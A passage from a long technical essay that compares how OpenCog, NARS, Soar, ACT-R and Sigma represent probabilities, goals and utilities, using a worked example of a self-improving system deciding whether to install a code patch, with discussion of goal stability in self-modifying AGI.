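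The standard formula also needs the overall shares s_B and s_C, which depend on the context. In Goertzel's example, "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life, but much less probable in cosmic physics. Similarly, the share of patches that make the system faster depends on whether the system counts last month's patches or every patch in its history.

Confidence, PLN's other number, depends on how much evidence supports a strength. In one version, the system has a probability distribution over the strength, and confidence depends on how narrow that distribution is. If 8 of the tool's first 10 patches were to the cache, a rough 95% range for the long-run share is 80% plus or minus 25 percentage points. If 800 of the first 1,000 were, the range is 80% plus or minus 2.5 points. The strength is 0.8 in both cases, but the confidence is much higher in the second.

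This second number helps a system decide whether to test a patch further. A breakage rate of 5% is below the break-even rate of 7.7% whether it comes from 1 failure in 20 trials or 100 in 2,000. A few more failures would hardly matter after 2,000 trials, but after 20 they could reverse the decision to install, so another test may be worthwhile.

### Goals and importance in OpenCog

The formulas so far concern only beliefs. OpenCog connects beliefs to action through rules of the form "in this context, this procedure achieves this goal", each with its own truth value. For example, the rule "when the system is idle, installing a cache patch makes it faster" might have a strength of 0.9. If no known procedure fits, a program learner called MOSES can look for one. MOSES evolves populations of small programs, scores each on a given measure, and builds new variants from the best. The scoring measure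 defines what counts as better, as the benchmark does in the random-search design.

OpenCog gives goals levels of importance and also has a mechanism for allocating attention. Every item in the Atomspace has a short-term importance, which affects how much processing it gets now, and a long-term importance, which affects whether it stays in memory. Importance spreads along links, so when the system pursues a goal, related facts and procedures get more attention too.

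To see how close this comes to expected utility, suppose the system scores each procedure a by

Σ importance(g) × P(g | context, a),

summed over goals g. In the patch example, the system could have two goals, "run faster" with an importance of 5 and "keep working" with an importance of 60. Leaving the code alone achieves only the second and scores 60. Installing an untested patch with a 10% chance of breaking the system scores 0.9 × 65, or 58.5, so the system leaves the code alone. The margin of 1.5 is the same as in the original calculation of expected utility. If the patch passes the test, the chance of breakage falls to about 5.3%, the score rises to about 61.6, and the system installs it.

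The match depends on two conditions. First, the value of achieving several goals must equal the sum of their separate values. This fails if "have a backup in Paris" and "have a backup in Tokyo" are separate goals and one backup is nearly as good as two, because adding the goals' importances then overstates the value of the second backup. A designer could correct this by adding goals for combinations of outcomes.

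Second, a goal's importance must measure how much achieving it is worth, not just how relevant it seems at the moment. Suppose nothing has broken for months, and the importance of "keep working" drifts down from 60 to 40. Leaving the code alone now scores 40, while installing the untested patch scores 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. The system installs it, even though a breakage would do as much damage as before. To prevent this, the designers would have to keep a goal's weight separate from the attention it receives.

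If both conditions hold, this kind of action selection maximises expected utility over the goals and procedures the system is considering. It would satisfy the mechanism claim, because a component multiplies probabilities by values. It would also satisfy the architecture claim, because other components could read those probabilities and values, even though the utility function consists of separate weighted goals. If attention sets the weights, the selection resembles expected-utility maximisation less closely, and the system can make choices that no fixed utility function over those outcomes would explain.

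### Keeping goals fixed, or letting them change slowly

A system that rewrites itself could also change its goals or their importance. Goertzel (2014) proposed GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) to prevent this. It can wrap around many kinds of base system and includes a powerful but specialised AI component that estimates probabilities. Goertzel gave what he described as an informal argument that such a system might preserve its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. He wanted to create systems that would be massively intelligent and able to improve themselves, but also "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive".

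In GOLEM, the probability estimator belongs to the wrapper, so the base system doesn't need one and could be a neural network or a random search with a benchmark. This suggests a narrower version of the architecture claim, that only the part of a system that supervises changes needs explicit probabilities and goals. But even a perfect wrapper would preserve the designers' mistakes along with their intentions, and the estimator would have to evaluate successors more capable than any it had evaluated before.

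Ten years after GOLEM, Goertzel (2024) also considered goals that change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* describes a tension between keeping a system's identity and letting it grow into forms its earlier versions could not understand. A metagoal is a goal about goals, such as keeping them the same or limiting how they change. Allowing goals to change departs from Omohundro's prediction that most systems will protect the goals they have.

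*Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) reports that part of the OpenCog community was developing a new version, OpenCog Hyperon, while the existing code, OpenCog Classic, was still used for practical work. Hyperon's design centres on a new programming language, MeTTa. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes MeTTa programs as part of the Atomspace, so the system's programs and beliefs are in the same store. A self-improving system built this way could keep a truth value for "this routine is safe to change" alongside the routine.

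Much of the design was still a plan in these years. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) lists a scalable Atomspace distributed over many machines among the key aspects of Hyperon's design. In December 2024, according to Goertzel, work on formalising PLN's semantics for Hyperon was still under way. A shared store for code and beliefs makes it easier to build a system that reasons about changes to itself, but that doesn't show that such reasoning would lead to improvements.

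### NARS: counting evidence

PLN began as an attempt to capture key features of the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) in a form compatible with probability theory. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, designed NARS and is still developing its logic. Wang's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a second edition of his main book on the logic in 2025 and a monograph in Chinese in 2026.

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited processing power, must respond in real time, and has to deal with problems that nobody anticipated. It can't compare its beliefs with the true state of the world, so a truth value in NARS measures only how far the system's own experience supports a statement. In Wang's lecture notes, *Evidence and Uncertainty*, black ravens are positive evidence for the statement "ravens are black", ravens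 of other colours are negative evidence, and anything that isn't a raven is irrelevant.

Let w⁺ be the amount of positive evidence for a statement and w the total amount. Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, defines

- frequency: f = w⁺ / w
- confidence: c = w / (w + k)
- expectation: e = c × (f − 1/2) + 1/2.

The constant k sets how much future evidence the system compares with the evidence it already has. With k = 1, if 8 of the tool's 10 patches were to the cache, the statement "the tool's patches are to the cache" has a frequency of 0.8, a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91, and an expectation of about 0.77. With no evidence, the expectation would be 0.5, and more evidence moves it closer to the frequency.

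In NARS, high confidence means that new evidence will change the frequency very little. If two more patches go elsewhere, 8 out of 10 becomes 8 out of 12, and the frequency falls from 0.80 to 0.67. With 800 out of 1,000, the same two patches would lower it only to about 0.798. Wang stresses on his course page *Artificial General Intelligence* that high confidence does not mean the frequency is close to a true probability.

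For evidence from direct observation, the difference from Bayesian reasoning is smaller than Wang's interpretation suggests. The expectation formula is equivalent to

e = (w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k).

A Bayesian estimating an unknown rate would calculate the same number for the next case if their prior were a symmetric beta distribution with a total weight of k. (Beta distributions are a standard family of priors for rates.) With k = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely. NARS and a Bayesian system could therefore make identical predictions about the next patch to the cache.

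They differ more over derived conclusions. Wang's deduction rule is

f = f₁ × f₂ and c = f₁ × c₁ × f₂ × c₂.

Suppose that each of the two premises from the PLN example rests on 10 observations, 8 of them positive for the first premise and 9 for the second. The conclusion that the tool's patches make the system faster then has a frequency of 0.72, a confidence of about 0.60 and an expectation of about 0.63. NARS does not use the 20% and the 30%, because it has no probabilities for single terms such as "patches to the cache".

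A confidence of 0.60 corresponds to only about 1.5 observations, so even a little direct evidence will outweigh the deduction. Suppose the system tries 10 of the tool's patches and 7 make it faster. NARS's revision rule adds this evidence to the evidence from the deduction, which gives a frequency of about 0.70 and a confidence of about 0.92. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, NARS stores a list of the observations behind each belief and doesn't apply the rule if the lists overlap. But the lists have a maximum length, so the system can miss an overlap between beliefs that rest on many observations.

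Goertzel compared the two logics for cases where PLN's term probabilities are very uncertain. In these cases PLN multiplies the two strengths, which for the patches gives 0.72, the same as the frequency in NARS. Goertzel found that the product of strength and confidence was also the same in both systems, but he used a different NARS deduction formula from Wang's 2010 rule. In his example, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.7 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.9, the product is about 0.302 in both. Under Wang's rule, the NARS product would be about 0.127, so the agreement doesn't hold for that version of NARS, which gives much lower confidence to conclusions drawn from chains of reasoning.

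### Beliefs that form no single distribution

In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, a 2015 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Wang and Hammer deny that truth values in NARS are probabilities. Each statement's truth value is based on its own evidence, so the values are not guaranteed to be consistent with one another. For example, a system might find that 20% of all patches are to the cache and that 90% of those cache patches make the system faster. From a different set of observations, it might find that only 10% of all patches make the system faster. No probability distribution fits these figures, because the cache patches that make the system faster would alone be 18% of all patches.

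A Bayesian can point out that such a system can be exploited if it treats its frequencies as betting odds. It would pay 18 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a random patch changes the cache and makes the system faster. It would also sell, for 10 cents, a ticket worth $1 if the same patch makes the system faster. Whenever the first ticket pays out, so does the second, so the system loses at least 8 cents.

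Wang answers that a system with limited resources can't keep all its beliefs consistent. A full probability distribution over 30 yes-or-no statements can require more than a billion numbers, and each extra statement doubles that number. Bayesians reduce it by assuming that many statements are independent, but Goertzel notes that such assumptions are always rough approximations in real cases. A system can therefore either hold consistent beliefs about a simplified world or base its beliefs on separate pieces of evidence and accept that those beliefs may conflict.

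PLN still has this problem, even though it uses probabilities. If s_C is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the deduction formula implies that −10% of the patches outside the cache make the system faster, and it returns 0.70 for the tool. The 0.70 looks reasonable but comes from premises that cannot all be true, so a system using the formula needs a separate consistency check.

### The case against decision theory

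Wang and Hammer also argue that decision theory is the wrong foundation for AGI, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They object to four of its assumptions:

- *The task* is to choose the best action from a list. In practice, finding or constructing the options is often the harder part. A system looking for a faster search routine doesn't start with a list of all possible routines.
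- *Beliefs* are probability distributions over the states that an action may lead to. But actions have consequences that nobody anticipated, and a real system's beliefs rarely describe a complete state.
- *Desires* form a single value function defined on all states. A general system has several goals that conflict and change, and it often has to work out how desirable a situation is.
- *The budget* covers whatever computation the method requires. But the time available varies from case to case, and even an efficient algorithm can miss a deadline.

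NARS considers one possible goal at a time and decides whether to pursue it. Its rules of action have the form "if this condition holds and the system takes this action, this result follows", much like OpenCog's. But it has no separate kind of number for value. The desirability of a statement S is the truth value of "if S, then D", where D stands for a state in which the system has achieved all its goals. D is only a device for designing the formulas, and the system's memory contains no description of it.

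Suppose the system has the goal of becoming faster, and deduction gives "install this patch" a desire value with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.73. The system then processes a second goal, to leave the code unchanged during an audit, and this gives the same action a frequency of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.8. With k = 1, as in Wang and Hammer's version, the revision rule combines these into a frequency of about 0.42. Whether the system still installs the patch depends on how high a frequency it requires. If it had run out of time before processing the audit goal, it would have acted on the frequency of 0.9.

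This procedure assigns explicit numbers to desirability but has no utility function covering all outcomes. Wang and Hammer interpret the frequency as the share of an action's consequences that are good, which leaves no obvious way to represent how good or bad each one is. If the loss from a breakage rises from 60 to 600, an expected-utility calculation gives it ten times the weight. In NARS, the designers or the system would have to represent the greater damage in another way, perhaps as a larger number of bad consequences.

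Bayesians usually reply that decision theory describes an ideal for real systems to approximate, so limits on time and memory are a reason for better approximations. Wang and Hammer acknowledge this reply, but answer that deciding well with enough resources and deciding well without them are different problems with different solutions. They add that a theory without any of the four assumptions would no longer be decision theory. They do accept that if the system has a complete list of actions and can take only one, NARS will choose the action that is best according to decision theory.

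Under bounded optimality, one can accept much of this criticism and still use expected utility to judge whole programs, without requiring the programs to calculate it. NARS might even be the best program for some machines by that standard. Wang and Hammer's argument therefore counts mainly against the mechanism and architecture claims. It counts against expected utility as a standard for designers only if the designers also lack a usable value function and a good description of the environment. They may well lack both when the system is meant to handle unforeseen problems. No one has yet compared NARS with a Bayesian system on enough tasks to show which wastes less.

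### Goals that lose their connection to the original

Because NARS derives new goals from old ones, its goals can drift without any change to its code. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Wang said that the goals a system actively pursues depend on its experience, so designers can't fix them in advance unless they also control all of that experience. He compared making an AI safe to educating a child. He added that even a system with the right goals could cause damage out of ignorance in a new situation, so nobody could guarantee safety.

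Muehlhauser agreed that a system's instrumental goals, those it pursues as a means to something else, would change with experience, but he expected advanced systems to preserve their final goals. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose reasoning is close to Omohundro's argument about successors.

The disagreement depends on whether the system keeps track of why it has each goal. Suppose it derives the goal "write fewer log entries" from "run faster", and engineers then install new storage so that logging no longer slows it down. A system that checks the derived goal against the original will drop the derived one. NARS may keep pursuing it, since Wang and Hammer say that the currently active goals are what matter and can come to conflict with the goal that produced them. Muehlhauser's argument applies only if the system identifies some goals as final and has time to compare its other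 goals with them. Wang doubts that a system with limited resources can always do this.

### The charge that OpenCog relies on certainty

OpenCog's critic on LessWrong was wrong about its logic, PLN, which has explicit probabilities and also measures how much evidence supports them. A single number for each belief doesn't provide that measure. In the special case of certainty, where both strengths in the deduction formula are 1, the conclusion also has a strength of 1 and PLN behaves like an ordinary theorem prover. Goertzel and colleagues made this one of their requirements. NARS isn't based on certainty either, although Wang denies that its numbers are probabilities. A designer can therefore reject probability theory without treating every belief as simply true or false.

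The critic would have had a better case against OpenCog's treatment of value. Cox's theorem gives Goertzel and his colleagues a reason to use the rules of probability for strengths, but no rule for how importance should rise, fall or spread between items. If a goal's weight depends on attention, a self-improving system that changed its attention mechanism to save time could also change what it was trying to achieve.

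## Soar, ACT-R and Sigma: rules with numbers attached

OpenCog and NARS keep numbers for how strongly the evidence supports each statement. Soar, which the LessWrong critic also accused of treating AI tasks as matters of certainty, keeps no such numbers for its facts. But it uses numbers to choose between actions, as does ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human behaviour. Sigma, a newer architecture related to both, represents almost everything with probabilities. Soar, ACT-R and Sigma are otherwise similar, so comparing them is a fairly direct way to see what explicit probabilities add.

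### How Soar chooses an action

Soar dates from the early 1980s. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes it as a fixed set of memories and processes to which programmers add knowledge. Working memory represents the current situation as symbolic triples, such as (patch-7, changes, cache) or (patch-7, test, passed). Procedural memory contains if–then rules. The possible actions, which Laird calls operators, include reasoning steps as well as physical movements.

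Soar repeats a cycle of five phases:

- *Input.* New perceptions and retrieved memories enter working memory.
- *Elaboration.* All rules whose conditions match fire in parallel. Some draw conclusions, some propose operators, and some evaluate the proposed operators by creating "preferences".
- *Selection.* A fixed procedure uses the preferences to pick one operator.
- *Application.* Further rules carry out the operator by changing working memory.
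- *Output.* Soar sends any commands to the motor system or other modules.

Most preferences in Soar are symbolic. They can rank one operator above another, treat two operators as equal, mark an operator as best or worst, or reject it. Suppose patch-7 has passed its test, and Soar's rules propose installing it, discarding it or testing it again. One rule rejects any test that the system has already run, and another ranks installing above discarding if the patch has passed. Soar then selects "install" without calculating any numbers.

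Soar attaches no probabilities to the facts in its working memory. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) lists what Soar records about a fact besides its content: which long-term memory it is a copy of, how the system derived it, how recently and often the system has used it, and which level of reasoning it belongs to. The fact that patch-7 is sound, for example, is either in working memory or absent from it. Because values can be numbers, a programmer can add a triple such as (patch-7, chance-of-breakage, 0.10), but would have to write rules to apply Bayes' rule to it, since Soar has no built-in process for that.

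### Impasses and chunking

If the preferences conflict or leave several operators tied, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a substate, where it uses the same cycle to choose an operator. For example, if no rule compares installing with discarding, Soar can simulate each action in the substate and compare the results. When it creates a preference for installing, the impasse ends and Soar deletes the substate.

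Soar also learns from the episode through a process called chunking. It traces the result back through the rules that produced it, and the facts those rules checked in the original situation become the conditions of a new rule. If the rules checked which module the patch changes and whether it passed the test, but not who wrote it, the new rule will rank installing above discarding for any cache patch that passed, so the next such patch will cause no impasse.

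Chunking is a form of compilation in Russell's sense, and the new rule omits the intermediate reasoning. But when the loss from a breakage changes, the rule may adapt better than the two-row table did. Suppose the original situation included the fact that this loss was 60, and the system used it while deliberating. The 60, or a comparison that it satisfied, then becomes one of the rule's conditions. If engineers change the figure to 600 and the condition no longer holds, the rule won't fire and the system will have to deliberate again. This protection depends on the loss being an explicit fact, because if a programmer had written the 60 into one of the rules used in the deliberation, the new rule would keep firing after the change.

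Chunking requires deliberation that always leads to the same result, so Soar does not chunk decisions that depended on numeric preferences. This prevents a choice that succeeded by luck from becoming a permanent rule. Laird plans to allow rules based on such decisions once the system has enough experience for them to be very probably correct, which would require at least a rough estimate of that probability.

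*CogRec* (2025) describes a Soar agent that asks a language model for advice at an impasse and uses chunking to turn the answer into a permanent rule. *CogRec* presents this as continuous and autonomous learning. But an ordinary Soar rule has no number for how reliable the advice behind it was, so a wrong answer could become a rule as easily as a right one.

### A number that merges chance and payoff

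Soar had no numeric preferences for about twenty years. In *Soar-RL* (2004), Nason and Laird wrote that they were adding reinforcement learning because symbolic processing, though sufficient for many tasks, was "inadequate (or at the very least extremely inefficient)" for encoding probabilities and numeric rewards. This supports part of the critic's complaint, although the method they added doesn't represent probability separately.

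A numeric preference estimates the total reward that will follow an operator. Soar's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the manual, gives the basic update as

Q ← Q + α [ r + γQ′ − Q ],

where Q is the present number, r is the reward received, and Q′ is the number for the next operator. The learning rate α determines how far each experience moves the number, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. By default, α is 0.3 and γ is 0.9.

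Suppose an operator gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and the task then ends, so Q′ is 0. At the default learning rate of α = 0.3, a success raises Q from 0 to 3, and two failures then lower it to 2.1 and 1.47. When Q is 3, a success adds 2.1 and a failure subtracts 0.9. Weighted by their probabilities, both changes are 0.63, so they cancel out on average. Q keeps fluctuating around 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 at the default learning rate and about 0.3 if α is 0.01.

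The 3 is an expected value, 0.3 × 10, but neither factor can be recovered from it. An operator that yields a reward of 6 half the time, or 3 every time, would also end up with a number near 3. If engineers doubled the reward from 10 to 20, the correct number would rise to 6 immediately, but Soar would have to try the operator many times to learn this. A system that stored the chance and the reward separately could compute the new value with one multiplication.

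The delay can lead to large losses. Suppose Soar has learned a value of about +1.6 for installing patches that pass the test, which is their expected utility when the loss from a breakage is 60. If that loss rises to 600, their expected utility falls to about −26.8. But only one in 19 of these patches breaks the system, so Soar will on average install 18 more sound patches, each seeming to confirm its policy, before one breaks the system and Soar learns of the larger loss.

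A programmer can prevent this by writing a rule that rejects patches to critical components. Soar considers numeric preferences only if the symbolic ones leave the choice open, so the new rule overrides the learned number immediately. Laird recommends using symbolic knowledge, where available, to avoid dangers, and reinforcement learning to handle the remaining uncertainty. Agents can also run without reinforcement learning, which is off by default according to the official Soar tutorial.

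### Weighted choices and what the numbers added

Numeric preferences also introduce chance into Soar's behaviour. In Nason and Laird's version, the probability of selecting operator i is

e^(Qᵢ/T) / Σ e^(Qⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the remaining operators and T is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is. With two operators whose numbers are 3 and 2, Soar selects the first 73% of the time if T is 1, but only 55% of the time if T is 5. These are probabilities of acting, and they serve to make Soar try operators that look worse at present. The 73% is not a belief that the first operator will work.

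Nason and Laird tested the mechanism in a game called Eaters, in which an agent collects food on a board. Bonus food is worth 10 points, normal food 5 and an empty square 0. An agent that learned one number for each kind of square ended up with 50.12, 29.38 and 5.66. These are much larger than the immediate rewards because each number combines the value of the food with the rewards the agent can expect from later moves.

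In tests after training, this agent performed identically to one with no numbers, whose symbolic rules preferred bonus food to normal food and normal food to empty squares. Only the order of the three values mattered. A designer who already knew the order gained nothing from the numbers, but the learning agent had worked it out from experience. A second agent also learned numbers for combinations of squares that it could reach on its next move, and added them to the first three. This took 56 more rules and improved performance slightly, mainly because the agent could choose between moves that looked equal one step ahead.

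The other test was a river-crossing puzzle. The agent received +1 for solving it and −1 for an illegal arrangement of passengers. It generally solved the puzzle by the end of 500 training runs, and it learned considerably faster when Nason and Laird added a symbolic rule that marked undoing the previous move as the worst option. The rule excluded an obvious waste of time, and the numbers guided choices that no rule covered.

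Soar agents can also calculate with explicit probabilities. In a case Laird describes, an agent used probabilistic reasoning in a substate to estimate expected values. Chunking then stored each estimate as the starting value of a numeric preference, which reinforcement learning adjusted. The probabilities were part of the agent's knowledge, and the architecture needed no special mechanism for them.

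The learned numbers are distinct structures that affect behaviour, but a Soar agent's rules cannot read or directly change them, as with the contents of Steiner's sealed modules. Soar partly satisfies the mechanism claim, because one of its components computes with expected values, but it doesn't satisfy the architecture claim.

### ACT-R gives up its separate probability

ACT-R attaches a utility to each rule and uses it to choose among the rules that match the situation. Until the mid-2000s, the formula was

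E = PG − C,

where P is the probability of achieving the current goal if the rule fires, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, usually measured in time. The programmer set G. The system learned C from experience and estimated P as the number of successes divided by the number of successes and failures.

Later versions replaced this with a single learned number:

U(n) = U(n − 1) + α [ R(n) − U(n − 1) ].

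Here U(n) is the rule's utility after its nth use, and R(n) is the reward it receives for that use, minus the time between the rule firing and the reward arriving. Subtracting this time serves the same purpose as C.

Suppose a rule achieves a goal worth 10 in 3 out of 10 attempts, and each attempt takes one unit of time. The old formula gives 0.3 × 10 − 1, or 2. In the new version, a success counts as 9 and a failure as −1, so the utility settles around 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1, which is also 2. The two versions therefore rank rules the same way as long as circumstances don't change.

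If the programmer raises the goal's value, G, to 20, the old formula immediately gives 5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new utility reaches about 4.0 on average after five more uses and about 4.7 after ten. But the new version may adapt faster when the chance of success changes. Suppose that chance rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after 1,000 uses. In its basic form, the old method counts all past attempts equally, so after 100 more uses its estimate of P is only about 0.33. The new utility covers almost 90% of the distance to its correct value in ten uses.

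The case for the new version came partly from psychology. In 2006, Wai-Tat Fu and John Anderson, ACT-R's principal developer, proposed a reinforcement-learning model inspired by research on the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in choosing actions. They wanted to explain how people's choices depend on the size, variability and delay of rewards as well as their probability. The old formula counted outcomes only as successes or failures, so it would rate a patch that did nothing the same as one that broke the system if both took the same time. A learned utility can include a reward of −60 for the breakage.

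Nason and Laird had already criticised the old formula for tying a rule's utility to a single goal, which they thought might make it hard for ACT-R agents to learn when goals changed or when there were several at once. In Soar, by contrast, many rules can contribute numbers for the same operator, and the numbers are added up. For example, in a maze, one rule might contribute −0.82 for going east from a particular square and another −5 because there is a monster in that direction, for a total of −5.82. This separates the reasons for avoiding the move, but each number still combines how likely something is with how bad it would be.

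ACT-R's history counts against the architecture claim, because its developers replaced a separate probability and goal value with one number. It is weaker evidence about what works best for a self-improving system, because ACT-R is mainly meant to model people, and a mechanism may model people better if it adapts slowly when a goal's value changes.

### Activation and the odds of needing a fact

ACT-R uses a second kind of number, activation, to decide which facts to retrieve from long-term memory. The activation of fact i is

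Aᵢ = Bᵢ + Σ Wⱼ Sⱼᵢ, where Bᵢ = ln( Σ tₖ^(−d) ).

The base level Bᵢ depends on the time tₖ since each earlier use of the fact and on a decay rate d, usually 0.5. The other term adds activation from the current context, in which each element j has a weight Wⱼ and an association Sⱼᵢ with the fact.

Anderson interpreted activation as the logarithm of the odds that the system will need the fact. (An event with probability p has odds p/(1 − p).) Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a number that measures how strongly the evidence favours the event. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into the addition in ACT-R's formula. The base level represents the odds before considering the context, and the associations represent the evidence from the context.

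Suppose the system used a fact about its cache 100 seconds ago and 400 seconds ago. The sum is 0.1 + 0.05, or 0.15, and its logarithm is about −1.9. Taken literally, odds of 0.15 mean a 13% probability of needing the fact now. Now suppose the system is considering a patch to the cache. If this context is four times as likely when the fact is needed as when it isn't, the odds rise to 0.6 and the probability to 37.5%. Measuring time in minutes would multiply all the base-level odds by about 7.7, so the absolute figures depend on the unit of time, but comparisons between facts don't.

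Anderson and Lael Schooler found support for this interpretation in 1991. They studied words in newspaper headlines, words in speech to children, and the senders of Anderson's email, and found that the odds of an item appearing again declined with time roughly as the formula predicts. Soar later adopted base-level activation for its own memory.

Activation measures whether the system will need a fact, not whether the fact is true. If a system often consults the statement that its backup works, that statement will have high activation even if the backup failed a month ago. Activation therefore can't replace the truth values that PLN and NARS attach to statements.

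In Anderson's analysis of memory, looking at a fact is worthwhile as long as pG exceeds C, where p is the probability of needing the fact, G is the gain from finding a needed fact, and C is the cost of looking. If G is 20 and C is 1, the search should stop when p falls below 5%, or log odds of about −2.9. A designer who built in −2.9 as a fixed threshold would leave G and C implicit, as in the 7.7% rule for patches.

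### Sigma's graphs of probabilities

Sigma combines ideas from Soar and ACT-R with graphical models, a technique from statistics and machine learning. *Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations* (2021) explains that programmers write in a high-level language of predicates and conditionals, which Sigma compiles into factor graphs. A factor graph represents a large function of many variables as a product of smaller functions. It has a node for each variable and each smaller function, and it connects each function to the variables it depends on.

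The patch test needs only two variables, one for whether the patch is broken and one for whether it passes. One function contains the prior probabilities, 0.1 for broken and 0.9 for sound. A second contains the chances of passing, 0.5 for a broken patch and 1 for a sound one. When the patch passes, the second function sends the message (0.5, 1) to the "broken" variable. Multiplying this by the prior, and rescaling so the results add up to 1, gives a 5.3% chance that the patch is broken, as Bayes' rule does.

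The benefit is greater with many variables. A full table for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries. If each variable depends directly on at most two others, 30 tables with at most eight entries each, or 240 in all, can replace it.

In each cycle, Sigma takes in new information, solves the graph by passing messages, makes decisions, learns and produces output. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) notes that factor graphs underlie Sigma's long-term memory, working memory, perception and motor control. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), symbolic and probabilistic constraints exchange messages, and decisions use the resulting beliefs. Of the three architectures, Sigma comes closest to the architecture claim in its use of probability. The designer or a learning process has to add the utilities, because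 a graph that puts the chance of breakage at 5.3% doesn't otherwise include how bad a breakage would be.

Sigma is evidence that a general architecture can use probabilities throughout, but not that doing so makes a system more capable. *Toward an Idiomatic Framework for Cognitive Robotics* (2021) argues that Sigma's commitments suit human-like intelligence but would make it harder to explore new ideas and technologies in a general framework for robots. The 2018 paper says that, to its authors' knowledge, Sigma was not equipped to work with large general knowledge bases.

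### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017, developers of the three architectures published the Common Model of Cognition, a description of what they agreed a human-like mind needs. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes it as an evolving consensus with sixteen assumptions. The model has two long-term memories, one for skills and one for facts. Both consist of symbolic structures with "quantitative metadata", or numbers about the symbols. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, give recency, probability and derived utility as examples of this metadata.

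The consensus therefore includes numbers but leaves open what they measure. Both Soar's learned preferences and Sigma's probabilities satisfy it. The model also describes specifically human-like minds, so agreement about it doesn't establish what every self-improving system needs.

ACT-R and Soar update their metadata automatically, and the agent can neither read nor change it. In his comparison of the two, Laird asked whether this restriction was necessary. He thought it might make sense to let an agent read some metadata, such as the activation of a retrieved fact, as a sign of how much to trust the retrieval. Letting the agent change metadata seemed more problematic to him, because the changes could interfere with the processes that maintain the metadata.

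The 2025 proposal by Laird and colleagues would give each module a working-memory buffer describing its current state. This could include confidence in a result, or an indication that the answer is in memory even though retrieval has failed. The buffer for working memory could include how desirable the situation is, and Sigma already has something similar. Agents could then reason about this information with their ordinary rules. They still couldn't inspect their long-term memories, so an agent could learn that a retrieval was doubtful but couldn't examine the utilities of all its rules.

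### Improvement within a fixed architecture

The largest Soar systems were simulated military pilots built in the 1990s, before Soar had numeric preferences. The aeroplane version, TacAir-Soar, had more than 8,000 rules and could fly every type of US tactical air mission in simulation. Rosie, a later Soar agent, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in natural language. Designers can therefore build capable systems for varied tasks without giving each belief a probability. Some information about probabilities may be implicit in the rules, because an expert who writes a rule for evading a missile has already considered how likely each manoeuvre is to work.

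These agents improve themselves only in limited ways. Learning can add rules and adjust numbers, but it cannot change the modules or the connections between them, and Soar agents cannot access the code that implements their architecture. Chunking mostly makes the system faster at reaching conclusions it could already reach by deliberating. Success within these limits is not evidence that such a system could keep improving itself indefinitely.

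Laird and colleagues describe how an agent might improve by reviewing its own behaviour. In their example, a robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for each item, and its instructor tells it to do better. The robot recalls what it did, notices that it keeps closing a door it is about to open, and learns not to close the door while items remain. None of these steps requires a probability or a utility function. But the instructor decided that the robot needed to improve, and the robot already had rules for analysing its memories.

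After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird thinks its greatest shortcoming is that it cannot "bootstrap" itself from the architecture and a set of innate knowledge into a broadly capable agent. Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance and cannot learn new abstract concepts or operators on its own. Laird suspects the cause may be that Soar lacks a sense of self and common-sense knowledge, or that its existing abilities are too narrow. He does not mention a lack of explicit probabilities. A critic who blames that lack would need to show that a similar architecture with probabilities throughout, such as Sigma, gets further without human help.

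## Experiments on trained networks

Sigma contains probabilities because its designers put them there. The designers of a neural network usually choose only how its units connect and how to score its outputs. Training then adjusts millions or billions of connection weights to improve the score. If training also produces calculations with probabilities and values, a system could have them without anyone having planned it.

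Suppose a trained network reads the record of a patch that has passed its test, and outputs "keep". Researchers could establish three different things about it:

- *Behaviour.* The network's decisions match those of an expected-utility maximiser on many patches. A large enough lookup table could do this too.
- *Decoding.* Researchers can recover the 5.3% chance of breakage from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce while it processes the record. They usually use a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations whose weights they fit to examples with known answers. But the 5.3% may be a by-product that the rest of the network ignores.
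- *Intervention.* Researchers alter the activations so that they encode 20% instead of 5.3%, and leave the record as it was. If the network now outputs "discard", the encoded probability helped to determine the decision.

Only an intervention supports the mechanism claim, because nothing else shows that the network computes with the quantity. Even then, a result from one trained network doesn't establish what every self-improving system must do, which is what the claim is about.

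### Predictions that match Bayes' rule

There is a general reason to expect Bayesian behaviour from training. A common method of scoring penalises a network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, set out the known result that the prediction with the lowest average penalty is

q(y | x, c) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | c) dθ,

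where θ is the unknown task, c the examples so far, x a new input and y its answer. For example, suppose each patch-writing tool has its own rate of producing sound patches, and all rates are equally common. After 7 sound patches out of 8, the best prediction for the next one is 8/10, by Laplace's rule. A network that outputs 0.8 gets the lowest average penalty however it arrived at the number.

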